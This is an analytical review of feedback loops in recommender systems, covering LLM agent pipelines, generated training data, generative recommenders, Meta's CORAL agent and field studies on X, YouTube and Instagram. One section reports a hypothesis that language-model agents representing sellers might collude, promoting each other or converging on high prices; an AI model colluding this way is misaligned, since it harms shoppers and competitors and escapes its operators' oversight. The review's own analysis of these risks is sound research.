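For the random users, the best multi-agent pipeline scored only 0.0012 higher than a single call, at more than four times the cost. Adding a critic made the rankings worse. Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo attribute this to error propagation: the critic had no outside facts to check against, so its comments on a good ranking were another source of mistakes. That is plausible, but the scores cover only the final rankings. Asking the ranker to revise its answer without criticism would show whether the comments or the revision itself made the rankings worse.

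Extra agents helped more when histories were varied. Planning first, then combining three rankings, raised the score by 2.5%. It may be sensible to use several agents only for complicated requests, as Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo recommend. The experiment used past purchases and a fixed list of products, so it tested how errors move within one request but not how they feed back through later data.

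### Agents with different goals

Agents in one pipeline usually serve the same company, but in a marketplace, a shopper's assistant might be rewarded for finding good value while a store's agent is rewarded for sales. The store's agent could learn which descriptions lead the assistant to accept a product, and the assistant could learn from which products the shopper keeps. Each would adapt to the other, and neither company would have the full record.

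Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo warn that language-model agents might collude. For example, agents representing different sellers could promote one another's products and push a competitor down the list. They support this warning with analogies to negotiation bots that developed a private shorthand in earlier research, and to language models running simulated firms, which might settle on high prices without being told to. They also cite a conceptual design in which sellers' agents could form alliances, and reports of polarization on Netflix and Facebook that didn't involve language-model agents.

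None of these involves recommender agents colluding on a real service, and Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo acknowledge that large real-world examples of emergent misbehaviour "remain relatively uncommon". Collusion in these systems is therefore a hypothesis. The price example is probably the most relevant, because it requires only that agents adapt to each other's behaviour, which marketplace agents would do.

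Collusion would also be easy to misdiagnose. A bakery's agent and a candle shop's agent might recommend each other because people buy cakes and candles together, and two agents might make the same choices because they use the same language model. Engineers could block messages between the two agents by setting their entries in the matrix C to zero, then see whether the pattern stops. If it continues, the agents might still be coordinating by responding to each other's public prices. Holding one agent fixed while the other adapts, as in the four-run test, would help check this.

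### When generated profiles become training data

Language models can also affect a recommender by writing some of the data it learns from. *EchoTrace* (Park, Lee and Lee, 2026) studied three existing systems that use a language model. In LLMRec, GPT-4o writes profiles of users and items. In Cold-Item Aug, GPT-4o reads a user's history and chooses which of two items with no recorded interactions the user would prefer. Its answer is added to the training data as if the user had made the choice. In A-LLMRec, a smaller language model generates the recommendations themselves.

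The study checks each system in three phases. It looks first at what the language model writes, then at the recommendations, and finally at what happens when people's reactions to those recommendations are fed back as training data.

Park and colleagues used film ratings from MovieLens, book purchases from Amazon and business reviews from Yelp. They trained each system on the earlier part of the data and divided the rest into five periods. In each period, every active user received as many recommendations as items they had actually consumed. The simulation then added new interactions to the data and retrained the system.

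A mixing coefficient, α, sets the share of new interactions that come from recommendations, and the rest come from what the user really did. For someone who watched ten films in a period, α = 0.5 adds five recommended films and five that the person watched. The main experiments set α to 1, so users consume exactly what the system recommends. Park and colleagues describe this as a stress test, not a realistic setting.

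In the first phase, GPT-4o guessed users' profiles, which can be checked against the real ages, genders and occupations in MovieLens. Its guesses did not match the data for 93% of occupations, 74% of ages and 25% of genders. It described many users as film critics, an occupation that doesn't exist in the dataset. Repeating the same request changed the inferred age 21% of the time. Poor guesses are unsurprising, since film ratings contain little information about someone's job, but the recommender then learns from them as if they were data.

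In phase 2, the recommendation phase, A-LLMRec sometimes recommended items that don't exist, such as a restaurant called "BistroChili's". These made up 4.1% of its recommendations on MovieLens, 7.4% on Amazon and 13.1% on Yelp. Park and colleagues also measured the popularity gap, which is the average popularity of the items recommended to a user minus that of the items the user consumed. LLMRec and Cold-Item Aug favoured popular items on all three datasets. A-LLMRec left the gap about the same or slightly reduced it, possibly because its invented items made the lists look more diverse.

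In Phase 3, the loop, the popularity gap widened further between the first and fifth periods. Errors in the profiles also persisted, with the error rate for occupations staying above 93%. There was less evidence that the profiles became more skewed. The share of MovieLens users that GPT-4o labelled male rose only from 85.9% to 86.8%, and on Amazon, where it labelled most users female, the male share fell from 12.4% to 11.9%.

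Park and colleagues divided MovieLens users into two groups according to how A-LLMRec represented them in the final period, then traced the same groups back to the start. The distance between the groups' centres had grown from 3.73 to 9.29. LightGCN, a conventional recommender without a language model, showed much weaker separation or no consistent trend.

The model represented the two groups more and more differently, which Park and colleagues interpret as polarization. But the groups had nearly identical mixes of film genres, and their recommendations had similar shares of popular and obscure items. The growing gap could cause problems later, but it is weak evidence that people were seeing polarized content. The method also tends to produce such a gap, because it selects groups that are far apart at the end. LightGCN went through the same procedure, so this selection can't easily explain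 the whole difference between the two models.

A-LLMRec's attention scores, which indicate how heavily the model weights each item in a user's history, point to a possible cause. For 86% to 92% of users, the item with the highest score was one the system had recommended earlier. With α at 0.5, this fell to between 45% and 65%. The model may give extra weight to its own recommendations in particular, or it may do so for recent items in general, half of which were real choices when α was 0.5.

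Real choices improved accuracy. On MovieLens, A-LLMRec's recall, the share of relevant items it found, fell by up to 6.2% over the five periods when users followed every recommendation (α = 1), but rose by 23.7% when half of the new interactions were real. Most people don't follow every recommendation, so the α = 1 results probably overstate the damage on an ordinary service.

The profile errors weren't specific to GPT-4o, since Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-14B also produced occupations outside the dataset's list. But the experiments don't establish an emergent effect, because they follow complete systems as they retrain, without a matching run in which the recommender stays fixed while the language model keeps writing new profiles. They show that generated errors can survive repeated retraining, but not how much of the change comes from interaction between the two models.

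### Do generative recommenders narrow feeds more than traditional ones?

In generative recommenders such as Kuaishou's OneRec, similar items have codes that start with the same numbers, so a small change in how likely the model is to generate a given first number can affect a whole group of similar items. In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether this makes feedback loops worse.

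One simulation study compared two generative models, TIGER and an open-source version of OneRec, with two traditional ones, SASRec and Mamba4Rec, which score every item separately. A language model simulated each user, with 4,905 users choosing office products and 19,412 choosing toys. In each of 15 rounds, every user received five recommendations and picked one, and the recommender retrained on the choices.

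One measure was the overlap between users' lists, calculated as the number of items two lists share divided by the number of distinct items across the two. Two five-item lists with one item in common have an overlap of 1/9, or 0.11. Another measure was the Gini coefficient of exposure across products.

| Model | Type | Final overlap, office products | Final overlap, toys | Gini for toys, first to last round |
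|---|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec | Traditional | 0.223 | 0.050 | 0.598 to 0.907 |
| Mamba4Rec | Traditional | 0.138 | 0.037 | 0.569 to 0.760 |
| TIGER | Generative | 0.108 | 0.014 | 0.933 to 0.970 |
| OneRec | Generative | 0.064 | 0.057 | 0.903 to 0.916 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that generative models are generally less prone to narrowing. The results for office products support this, since the generative models had less overlap and kept more of the finer product categories in circulation. Exposure was still highly concentrated under all four models by the end, with Gini coefficients between 0.966 and 0.993. The results for toys are less clear. TIGER had the least overlap but OneRec had the most, and exposure ended up more concentrated under both generative models than under either traditional one. However, exposure under the generative models had been highly concentrated from the first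 round, so the loop changed it less.

The study also found narrowing inside the generative models that product counts would not show. It measured the entropy of the numbers at each position in the codes, which is high when a model uses many numbers about equally often. For TIGER on office products, entropy fell by 53.6% at the first position, 40.4% at the second and 13.4% at the third. The ten most common first numbers accounted for 27% of recommendations at the start and 87% at the end. Users could still receive different products, but those products came from fewer regions of the catalogue.

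For TIGER on office products, codes based on which items people interact with led to a greater loss of variety than codes based on product descriptions, probably because interaction-based codes carry over existing popularity patterns. For OneRec on toys, the effect was partly reversed. After 15 rounds on toys, the largest version of OneRec (3 billion parameters) still used 129 of the 256 possible first numbers, while the smallest (0.5 billion) used 63. The benefit of size was weaker for office products.

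Yang and colleagues ran each configuration only once. Burghardt and Lerman's simulations showed that an early accident can change which items become popular, so small differences such as 0.050 versus 0.057 mean little without repeated runs. Yang and colleagues also didn't calibrate the simulated users against real behaviour, and they caution against treating the amount of narrowing in their simulation as an estimate for real services.

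### An agent that keeps adjusting a live recommender

Meta has put a language-model agent in a feedback loop with real users. *CORAL* (Azhar, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agent changes the settings of a live recommender every three days, but doesn't choose posts or videos for anyone. On one video service, it decides how many candidates each retrieval source may contribute. Engineers had typically chosen this setting by hand and seldom revised it.

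In each cycle, the agent receives figures on how many items each source supplied, how far those items got through the later stages and how often people engaged with them. It also gets notes from the previous three cycles, including its own assessments, its past decisions and their measured effects. It then proposes a new budget for each source. A conventional optimization program adjusts the proposal if it would exceed the total budget, and the new budgets take effect. People supervise the process, and automatic limits cap the size of each change.

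The agent improved with experience, though not steadily. Its first proposal slightly increased watch time but had no significant effect on the number of viewing sessions. In the second round it moved budget more aggressively, overcorrected, and produced no significant gain. After several more cycles, it reached settings that increased sessions by 0.16% and watch time by 0.15% at no extra serving cost. When it chose separate settings for different groups, sessions among new users rose by 0.23%.

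On a second service, the agent decided how much computing power to spend on each group of users. It first found savings worth millions of dollars a year in some groups. Extending the approach to others increased the savings by 44% without a significant change in engagement. The language-model calls for each deployment cost only tens of dollars, so other platforms could afford to try something similar.

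These are live A/B tests involving millions of users, so they are much stronger evidence of what an agent can do than the simulations are. But the tests measure engagement and cost, and Azhar and colleagues don't report whether people's feeds became more or less varied.

The agent also adds a new loop around the models it adjusts, because it cuts the budget of sources whose candidates get little engagement. The clock-repair video in the earlier example got little engagement partly because the ranker had too little data to score it well. An agent like CORAL could respond by cutting the budget of the source that supplied the video, leaving the ranker with even less data. Azhar and colleagues don't report testing for this. The agent would also have difficulty detecting it, because its notes cover only about nine days. If the damage built up over several months of retraining, each cycle would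 look like a small change in outside conditions.

CORAL's agent adapts entirely through its notes, and its language model's parameters never change. To hold it fixed in the four-run test, Meta would therefore have to freeze the agent's notes and the recommender's current settings while the ranker and retrieval models went on learning.

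## What has been observed on real platforms?

Studies of real platforms show that recommendation algorithms can change what people see, whom they follow and sometimes what they think about politics. These studies show much less about how a platform's components interact, because outside researchers can rarely change one component while holding the rest fixed.

What a field study can show depends on what it compares. When a study compares an algorithmic feed with a chronological one, any component behind the feed could have caused the difference. A difference between accounts that accept a platform's follow suggestions and accounts that ignore them comes mainly from the algorithm that makes those suggestions. Showing that components interact requires meeting a higher standard, the four-run test described earlier. Researchers have found paths from one component to another on Twitter and its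 successor, X, but this evidence does not meet that standard.

### Where follow suggestions lead

A model that suggests accounts to follow can change which candidates reach the feed's ranker. Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of Twitter's account suggestions in *Echo Chambers in the Age of Algorithms*.

Duskin and colleagues created 20 accounts before the 2022 US midterm elections. Each began by following one candidate in a close Senate race. Half then followed everyone in Twitter's "Who to Follow" box, twice a day. The others ignored the box and followed accounts that their existing contacts had retweeted. Each account kept following more people for three to eight weeks, until it followed about as many as a typical follower of the same candidate. The researchers compared the accounts with 928 real followers.

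| | Accepted Twitter's suggestions | Followed accounts that contacts retweeted | Real followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning contacts, Republican start | 19.6% | 78.9% | 42.5% |
| Left-leaning contacts, Democratic start | 40.5% | 51.2% | 46.7% |
| Posts about false or misleading election claims, Republican start | 0.21% | 0.74% | 0.62% |
| Posts about false or misleading election claims, Democratic start | 0.076% | 0.065% | 0.11% |

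The suggestions led to groups in which many accounts followed one another, a structure typical of echo chambers. But these groups were more politically mixed than those the other accounts reached through retweets. The contrast was greatest for accounts that started with a Republican. Those that accepted the suggestions also had far less potential exposure to misleading election claims.

This is evidence against the idea that follow suggestions alone create political echo chambers, but it comes from very few accounts. Each combination of party and method had five accounts, and Twitter suspended one of the 20. Duskin and colleagues acknowledge that an unusual suggestion early on could therefore greatly affect an average. Algorithms also affect the comparison with retweets, since people often retweet posts that Twitter's feed has shown them.

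The study also counted everything the followed accounts posted, not only what Twitter's ranker would have selected. It therefore shows how the suggestions affected the ranker's candidate posts, but not the feed itself.

Duskin and colleagues also cite earlier research that found that when Twitter introduced "Who to Follow" in 2010, follower counts rose across the platform, but they rose more for accounts that were already popular.

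### Whom people follow after using X's algorithm

The feed can also influence which accounts users follow. The best evidence comes from the experiment on X mentioned earlier (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*).

In the summer of 2023, researchers randomly assigned US users to either the algorithmic feed or the chronological one, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The main sample had 4,965 people. About three quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand and the rest the chronological one, so the experiment could measure the effects of both turning the algorithm on and turning it off.

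Turning the algorithm on shifted some opinions to the right. For example, 25.2% of people who switched to the algorithm considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. It didn't significantly change which party people supported or how they felt about the other side. Turning the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these political measures.

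The algorithm also changed whom people followed. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who were switched to the algorithm followed a conservative account by the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on it. Each group had fewer than 300 people, so the difference amounts to about ten people. However, Gauthier and colleagues found a significant increase in following conservative activists (p = 0.010) and no significant difference in following liberal accounts.

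A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts in each participant's algorithmic and chronological feeds. Among people whom the experiment had switched to the algorithmic feed, the chronological feed contained 9 percentage points more posts from conservative accounts, an increase of 60%. The chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts in order of time, so the algorithm had no direct influence on it, but affected it indirectly by changing whom people followed.

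It is less certain that people keep these follows after the algorithm is switched off. Among people who started on the algorithmic feed, those who moved off it followed much the same kinds of accounts as those who stayed. Gauthier and colleagues infer that people keep the follows they acquire through the algorithm. This is plausible, but it combines findings from two different groups. Nobody in the experiment had the algorithm switched on and then off again, so the experiment didn't directly test whether people keep new follows after the switch.

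Differences between the two groups may also have affected the results. The algorithmic feed was X's default, so people on the chronological feed had chosen to switch. Those who had switched were somewhat older and more educated on average. Adjusting for such characteristics didn't remove the difference between the effects of turning the algorithm on and turning it off, but personality or a desire for control could still explain part of it.

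Other evidence supports the finding that X's feed as a whole leaned right. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* ran 1,120 artificial accounts on X in the weeks after the 2024 election. The algorithm increased right-leaning content for both left- and right-leaning accounts, and reduced left-leaning content for right-leaning ones. Neither study can show which of X's components caused the lean.

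### Why turning off an algorithm may change little

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta moved some Facebook and Instagram users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one. According to Gauthier and colleagues, this substantially changed the political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but had no detectable effect on polarization or political attitudes. A possible explanation is that users kept following the same accounts after the switch. Li and Gao cite a related experiment in which showing people less content from like-minded sources also had no measurable effect on attitudes.

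These users had already built lists of friends, pages and accounts, some of them probably through earlier recommendations. A chronological feed would still contain posts from those sources. The experiment therefore measured the effect of removing the ranker from an established network, which may differ from the effect of never having had one.

Experiments in which people leave Facebook are consistent with this. Gauthier and colleagues cite one from 2018 in which leaving reduced political polarization. But leaving Facebook also removes its groups, messages and arguments with relatives, and frees up time for other things. The experiment measures the effect of the entire platform, so it can't show that the network of follows was responsible.

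The lack of an effect on Facebook may also mean that its algorithm had less political influence than X's, since X in 2023 had a lot of political content and a different owner. A better test would be to turn the algorithm on for Facebook users who had never had it, but such users would be hard to find.

### Search and suggestions on Instagram

Serious harm on Instagram has involved two different ways of finding accounts. In June 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied the abuse of online platforms, reported on large networks of accounts, apparently run by minors, that advertised self-generated sexual material for sale. *Cross-Platform Dynamics of Self-Generated CSAM* (child sexual abuse material) (Thiel, 2023) identified Instagram as the main platform for these networks.

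The Wall Street Journal's *Instagram Connects Vast Pedophile Network* (2023) reports that the Observatory used hashtags associated with underage sex to identify 405 sellers. Instagram also suggested purported sellers and buyers to test accounts immediately after they viewed a single account in the network. Following a few of these suggestions filled a test account with content that sexualized children.

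Someone who found one seller through a hashtag could therefore reach others through recommendations, without searching again. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Addressing the distribution of illicit sexual content by minors online* lists recommendation algorithms and direct messaging among the features that helped connect buyers and sellers. A news report in the AI Incident Database quotes the study as giving particular weight to Instagram's "effective recommendation algorithm". Such algorithms ordinarily suggest accounts similar to those a person has viewed, and here that directed people to more abuse.

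The investigation clearly documents harm, but it doesn't measure how much each feature contributed. That would require comparing similar test accounts, some with suggestions switched off, some with hashtag search restricted, and some with both changes. The evidence also doesn't show that the models behind search and suggestions learned from each other. Hashtag search can work by looking up a word, without a learned model.

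### YouTube's recommendations and its viewers

YouTube recommends videos in several places, including the homepage and a sidebar beside the current video. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) compared bots that copied real people's viewing with bots that followed YouTube's recommendations, in order to separate the effect of the recommendations from viewers' own choices.

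The study drew on the browsing histories of 87,988 Americans, recorded between October 2021 and December 2022. Its main experiment used 125 of these users, deliberately including many viewers of far-right videos, although such histories made up only 1.1% of those sampled.

For each selected user, four bots watched the same 60 videos. One of them then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. Another always took the first recommendation in the sidebar, a third picked at random from the sidebar, and a fourth picked at random from the homepage. Hosseinmardi and colleagues then calculated

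user preference = slant of the person's videos − slant of the recommended videos

For right-leaning viewers, a positive result means the person watched videos that were more partisan than the ones YouTube would have recommended. For example, if the videos a person watched next had an average slant of 0.20 and the recommended ones averaged 0.12, the preference would be 0.08.

All three ways of following recommendations produced a less partisan selection on average. The difference was small for centrist viewers and grew with the number of far-right videos in a person's history. It was largest for the homepage. The bots' selections also did not drift meaningfully towards the extremes over the 60 videos.

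In a second experiment, bots with a far-right viewing history switched to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, whether the bot had previously watched 30 videos or 120. The homepage took longer to change, especially after the longer history.

The homepage and sidebar therefore responded to the same change in behaviour at different speeds. An auditor who checked only the sidebar could conclude that the old history no longer mattered, even though the homepage was still recommending far-right videos. Clicking one of those videos would add it to the viewing history and could bring similar recommendations back to the sidebar. The experiment didn't test this because the bots kept watching moderate videos whatever the homepage offered.

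### Do slanted recommendations change opinions?

Hosseinmardi and colleagues measured what people watch but not what they believe. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured both, with almost 9,000 Americans on a site designed to look like YouTube.

In three experiments, Liu and colleagues showed participants a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then let them choose up to four more from altered lists of real YouTube recommendations. A balanced list contained two videos from each side of the issue, while a slanted list contained three from the same side as the previous video and one from the other.

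Slanted lists changed what people watched, raising the share of liberal videos that participants chose by 6 percentage points among liberals and lowering it by 12 points among conservatives. If participants had picked at random, the share would have shifted by about 12 points in both groups.

Opinions hardly changed, and most effects were statistically indistinguishable from zero. The two exceptions came from one experiment on the minimum wage. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), opinions shifted by 0.03 among conservatives and by 0.05 among moderates who began with a conservative video. In a fourth experiment, assigning people to a sequence of increasingly extreme videos, rather than one of constant extremity, had no detectable effect.

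A lack of participants can't easily explain these results, because the first three experiments could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04. The choice of first video also measurably affected moderates in some conditions, so the videos could persuade people.

But the average session lasted only 23 minutes, so the experiments provide little evidence about effects over months, a possibility Liu and colleagues explicitly leave open. The recommendations also weren't personalized to each participant's past viewing, so the experiments isolate the effect of a slanted list but don't reproduce a recommender that learns from its user.

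### Replies as fuel for X's ranker

A feedback loop can also give people more of what they react to but don't want. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) propose such a loop in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*.

Epstein and colleagues recruited 715 US users of X in September and October 2024. A browser extension collected posts from their feeds, and participants answered questions about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and personal freedom. A language model labelled the values expressed in each post. The researchers examined which posts from followed accounts the algorithm was more likely to promote. They looked only at followed accounts to separate the algorithm's selection of posts from its search for unfamiliar authors.

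Rank correlation measures how closely two rankings of values agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse order. The average correlation between people's stated values and the values in posts from accounts they followed was 0.30. Between their stated values and the values the algorithm promoted, it was −0.15. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). In a replication, the correlation was again negative for Democrats but slightly positive for Republicans.

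Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies could help explain this. People mostly liked and reposted content that matched their values, but their replies matched less well, and Democrats' replies slightly conflicted with their stated values. Replies made up only 6.8% of reactions, but in X's 2023 code a predicted reply counted 27 times as much as a predicted like.

Suppose a person likes 93 posts and replies to seven. With the 2023 weights of 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply, the likes are worth 46.5 points and the replies 94.5. If all seven replies argue with posts the person dislikes, a system that predicts these reactions accurately could rank similar posts highly. The person then sees more of these posts, writes more angry replies and gives the ranker more data of the same kind.

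The study doesn't show this happening over time. Its data on individual reactions cover just 24 hours and include 961 labelled reactions from 149 people. If 6.8% of those were replies, the finding depends on about 65 replies. Epstein and colleagues say a causal test is still needed. Epstein told Gault (2026), in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, that the reason for the difference between the parties was unknown. X might have more right-wing content, or Democrats might be more inclined to engage with posts they disagree with.

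X later reduced the reply weight, which offers a possible test of the proposed loop. If the loop is important, the mismatch should have fallen most among people who often reply to posts they dislike. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) reports in *斯坦福大学研究* that Nikita Bier, a former head of product at X, said the platform had changed its algorithm and cut recommendations of anger-provoking content about tenfold. This claim is second-hand and has no supporting data, so it can't establish whether replies were the cause.

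### Do people simply get what they want?

If people choose partisan or extreme content for themselves, a recommender may mostly reflect their demand. Substantial evidence supports this, particularly for YouTube.

The counterfactual bots received less partisan videos than the people they copied had watched. Hosseinmardi and colleagues review studies that track real viewers, which found that consumption of radical videos doesn't increase on average over time or during a viewing session, and that it is closely related to what people read and watch elsewhere. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that viewers often reach such videos through links on other websites, and that people who watch extreme channels tend to subscribe to them.

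In Liu's experiment, participants chose videos from their own side 4 to 5 percentage points more often than chance would predict, even when the lists were balanced. In an experiment on Twitter, accounts that followed people retweeted by their contacts ended up in more partisan networks than accounts that followed the platform's suggestions.

The demand explanation is strong because it accounts for results from quite different methods. Viewing patterns also support it. If YouTube were steadily drawing typical viewers towards extreme content, they should watch more of it as they use the site more, but on average they don't.

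However, these studies measure people's preferences after the platform has had a chance to influence them. Suppose 10% of the videos a person watched were partisan when they joined YouTube, and recommendations helped raise this to 40% over two years. Researchers then train bots on the person's recent history. The person keeps choosing 40% partisan videos, while only 30% of the recommended videos are partisan. The study would correctly find that the recommender is now more moderate than the user, but it would count the earlier change as the user's own preference.

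The panel studies make this story unlikely for the average viewer, but it could still apply to a small group. The bots copied viewing histories from 2021 and 2022, so the bot study can't show what YouTube's recommendations did before the company changed its algorithm in 2019.

Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithm changed whom people chose to follow, which is more direct evidence that demand and recommendation are hard to separate. A researcher who later treated the follow list as a record of independent preferences would attribute part of the algorithm's effect to the user.

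"Demand" can mean what users do or what they say they want. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* compares the two on Twitter. Twitter's own tests had shown that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement-based feed than with the chronological one. But when asked, people only slightly preferred the tweets it selected, and they were less likely to prefer its political tweets. A ten-minute argument with a stranger counts as demand if demand is measured by time spent, but the user might have been happier without it.

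User demand therefore explains well why most partisan YouTube viewers keep watching partisan videos from one session to the next. It explains less well what happens on X, where the algorithm helped shape whom people followed and promoted posts that poorly matched their stated values. Neither case shows how much content would exist, or who would make it, if platforms ranked content differently.

### When creators adapt to the ranking

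People who post content can see which of their posts do well and make more like them. In a November commentary, *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, Clementson (2026) argues that engagement ranking gradually changes the supply of messages available to everyone. Short experiments could therefore find little effect on readers' opinions even if ranking were making the whole information environment worse.

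Suppose, for example, that 20% of political posts are angry before a platform introduces ranking. Ranked angry posts reach more people, so authors write more of them, and after two years the share is 40%. A researcher then randomly assigns readers to an algorithmic feed, where 45% of political posts are angry, or a chronological one, where 40% are. The researcher finds a difference of 5 percentage points, although the share of angry posts in the algorithmic feed is 25 points higher than what readers saw before ranking.

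Both groups in this experiment read posts by the same authors, who have already adapted to the ranked feed. Running the experiment for a year instead of seven weeks wouldn't change this, because readers on the chronological feed would still see posts written for the ranked one. The 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram, which Clementson says lasted three months, have the same limitation, as does the experiment on X. Liu and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation in their own work, in which they treated the existing supply of YouTube videos as largely fixed.

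There is some evidence that authors have an incentive to adapt. In the experiment on X, posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. But this doesn't show how authors responded, or that ranking caused the difference, since the algorithm also selects posts that are already popular.

Stanford Internet Observatory's *An update on the SG-CSAM ecosystem* reports that networks selling self-generated child sexual abuse material on Instagram changed their tactics after several companies, briefed by the researchers, took measures against them. This suggests that content suppliers can respond to changes on a platform. However, these sellers were trying to avoid enforcement, which is different from learning what a ranker rewards.

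To test Clementson's argument directly, a platform could randomize authors instead of readers. It would give angry posts the same reach as calm ones for one group of authors and leave the ranking unchanged for another. After several months, researchers would need to compare what the two groups had written, not just the views and likes their posts received, because the experiment changes those by design.

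Creators who adapt to a recommender could also create a hidden feedback loop between components that share no data or code. If a video maker starts using startling openings because they do well on TikTok, and uploads the same videos to YouTube, TikTok's ranker has indirectly changed YouTube's catalogue. YouTube's candidate generators and rankers then learn from reactions to those videos.

### Do any of these observations pass the test for an emergent effect?

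None of these studies ran the test, which requires researchers to control whether two components continue to learn. The studies changed or observed what people saw but did not control what the models learned.

Gauthier and colleagues changed participants' feed settings on X, but X could go on training its models on data from all its users. A few thousand participants would have had very little influence on that training. Both groups therefore used a platform with essentially the same models, so the difference between them reflects exposure to the algorithm, not the effects of letting components learn together.

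The experiment still provides the best evidence that one component can affect another. The algorithmic feed influenced the follow list, which in turn influenced the chronological feed. But a follow list isn't a learned component, and the chronological feed doesn't learn from people's reactions. The audit of "Who to Follow" started with follow recommendations, but it didn't measure how the feed's ranker responded to the new follows. Even together, the two studies don't show a complete loop between two learning models.

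On Instagram, either hashtag search or account suggestions could have led people to harmful accounts on its own. The YouTube study found that two sets of recommendations adjust at different speeds, which is consistent with separate models, but it didn't test whether one set changes the other. The loop that Epstein and colleagues propose needs only one ranker and its users, so confirming it wouldn't show an emergent effect between components.

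Kuaishou's live test of OneRec-V2, described earlier, comes closer in one respect, because engineers deliberately changed which system's recommendations supplied a model's training data. But they didn't compare both systems learning together with each learning while the other stayed fixed, so they couldn't tell whether learning together had any effect beyond the separate ones.

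## Can simulation reveal these effects before release?

In a simulation, a tester can choose which components keep learning, a control that the field studies lacked. Another reason to simulate, given in *PolicySim* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), is that an A/B test on a live platform reveals a risk only after it has reached users. But the tester must also simulate the users, and the results depend on how those simulated users behave.

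### Building a simulation that can expose interaction

Suppose a video service wants to test a new candidate generator and a new ranker together. The tester first needs a rule for what simulated users choose. A common one is the multinomial logit model, which gives each item a value v for the user and sets

P(user picks item i) = e^(v_i) / Σ e^(v_j)

If three videos have values of 2, 1 and 0, the user picks them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. The user should also be able to pick nothing, since people ignore most of what a feed shows them.

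In the retraining simulations that Barlacchi and colleagues ran, users who follow recommendations pick from the list in proportion to the recommender's own scores. This is convenient, but if the recommender scores a video too highly, users choose it too often, and the log then appears to confirm the error. A test for interaction is safer if choices depend on values that are unavailable to all of the models. *Understanding Longitudinal Dynamics of Recommender Systems with Agent-Based Modeling and Simulation* (2021) lists other behaviour to specify, including how long people stay on the service, how often they consume something and how likely they are to leave feedback.

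The tester also needs a rule for how tastes change, such as Jiang and colleagues' rule that a click raises interest and a refusal lowers it. Running a second version with fixed tastes is useful because any narrowing that remains can't come from changes in what people like.

The generator and the ranker each need their own parameters, features and training data, and the log should contain reactions only to videos that users saw. According to *Diagnostic-Guided Dynamic Profile Optimization for LLM-based User Simulators in Sequential Recommendation* (2025), most existing simulators use a static recommender, which can't produce a retraining loop.

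Each model then retrains on a schedule over six simulated months, for example nightly for the ranker and weekly for the generator. Varying the schedule is useful because if feeds narrow only when both models retrain on the same night, the platform may be able to solve the problem by staggering the updates.

Finally, the tester runs the four combinations of learning and frozen models. Random variation affects this test more than a simple comparison because the interaction term I combines four noisy results. If the number of topics in a feed varies between identical runs with a standard deviation of 3, I has a standard deviation of 6 when the four runs are independent. Averaging 30 sets of runs reduces this to 6/√30, or about 1.1, which is precise enough to detect the loss of 6 topics in the earlier example but not a loss of 1. Using the same users and random numbers for all four runs in a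 set usually reduces the noise further.

Before trusting a negative result, the tester should check that the simulator can detect an interaction that is known to exist. The two cycling recommenders described earlier are a suitable test, since viewing should settle when only one learns and keep growing when both learn.

### What RecSim NG and T-RECS let a tester specify

Two open-source toolkits provide many of these parts. Google's *RecSim NG* (Mladenov, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) treats the simulated world as a set of variables. Each variable has a starting distribution and a rule for its next value, and the tester states which other variables that rule depends on.

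This suits hidden feedback loops because the tester can control what each component observes. The simulator tracks everything, but in the headphones example the product model could receive only sales data and the review model only clicks on reviews. The tester can freeze a model by adding a rule that copies its parameters' previous values. RecSim NG can also estimate parameters from recorded behaviour, even for things that aren't logged, such as a user's satisfaction.

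T-RECS (Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues, 2021), a Python package from Princeton University, is simpler. It divides a simulation into users, items, content creators and a model that connects them. Three lines of code can simulate 1,000 users and 10,000 items for 100 steps. Users, creators and the recommender can all change during a run, and testers can add their own measurements. However, the package has only one module for the algorithm, so a tester would have to build a separate generator and ranker inside that module.

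Lucherini and colleagues argue that RecSim NG suits experts who already know its specialized libraries, while anyone comfortable with basic Python can use T-RECS. They also reviewed 15 earlier simulations and found that 12 had been developed independently. When independently developed simulations disagree, it is hard to tell whether the theory or the code caused the difference.

*Demonstrating Principled Uncertainty Modeling for Recommender Ecosystems with RecSim NG* (Mladenov, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) simulates creators as well as users, and the creators publish less when their work gets less engagement. A recommender that always picks the best match for each user gradually drives out niche creators, and their audiences end up with mainstream content that they enjoy less. A second recommender accounts for the risk of losing creators and spreads attention a little more widely, which leaves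 users more satisfied overall. Clementson argues that short experiments on readers would miss this kind of change in supply.

### Friend suggestions and changing opinions

In *The Effect of People Recommenders on Echo Chambers and Polarization*, Cinus, Minici and colleagues (2021) looked for the conditions under which friend suggestions create echo chambers. They generated networks of 400 people with about 5,500 follow links. One setting, homophily, is the chance that a person starts with their community's opinion instead of a random one. Another, modularity, controls how separate the communities are.

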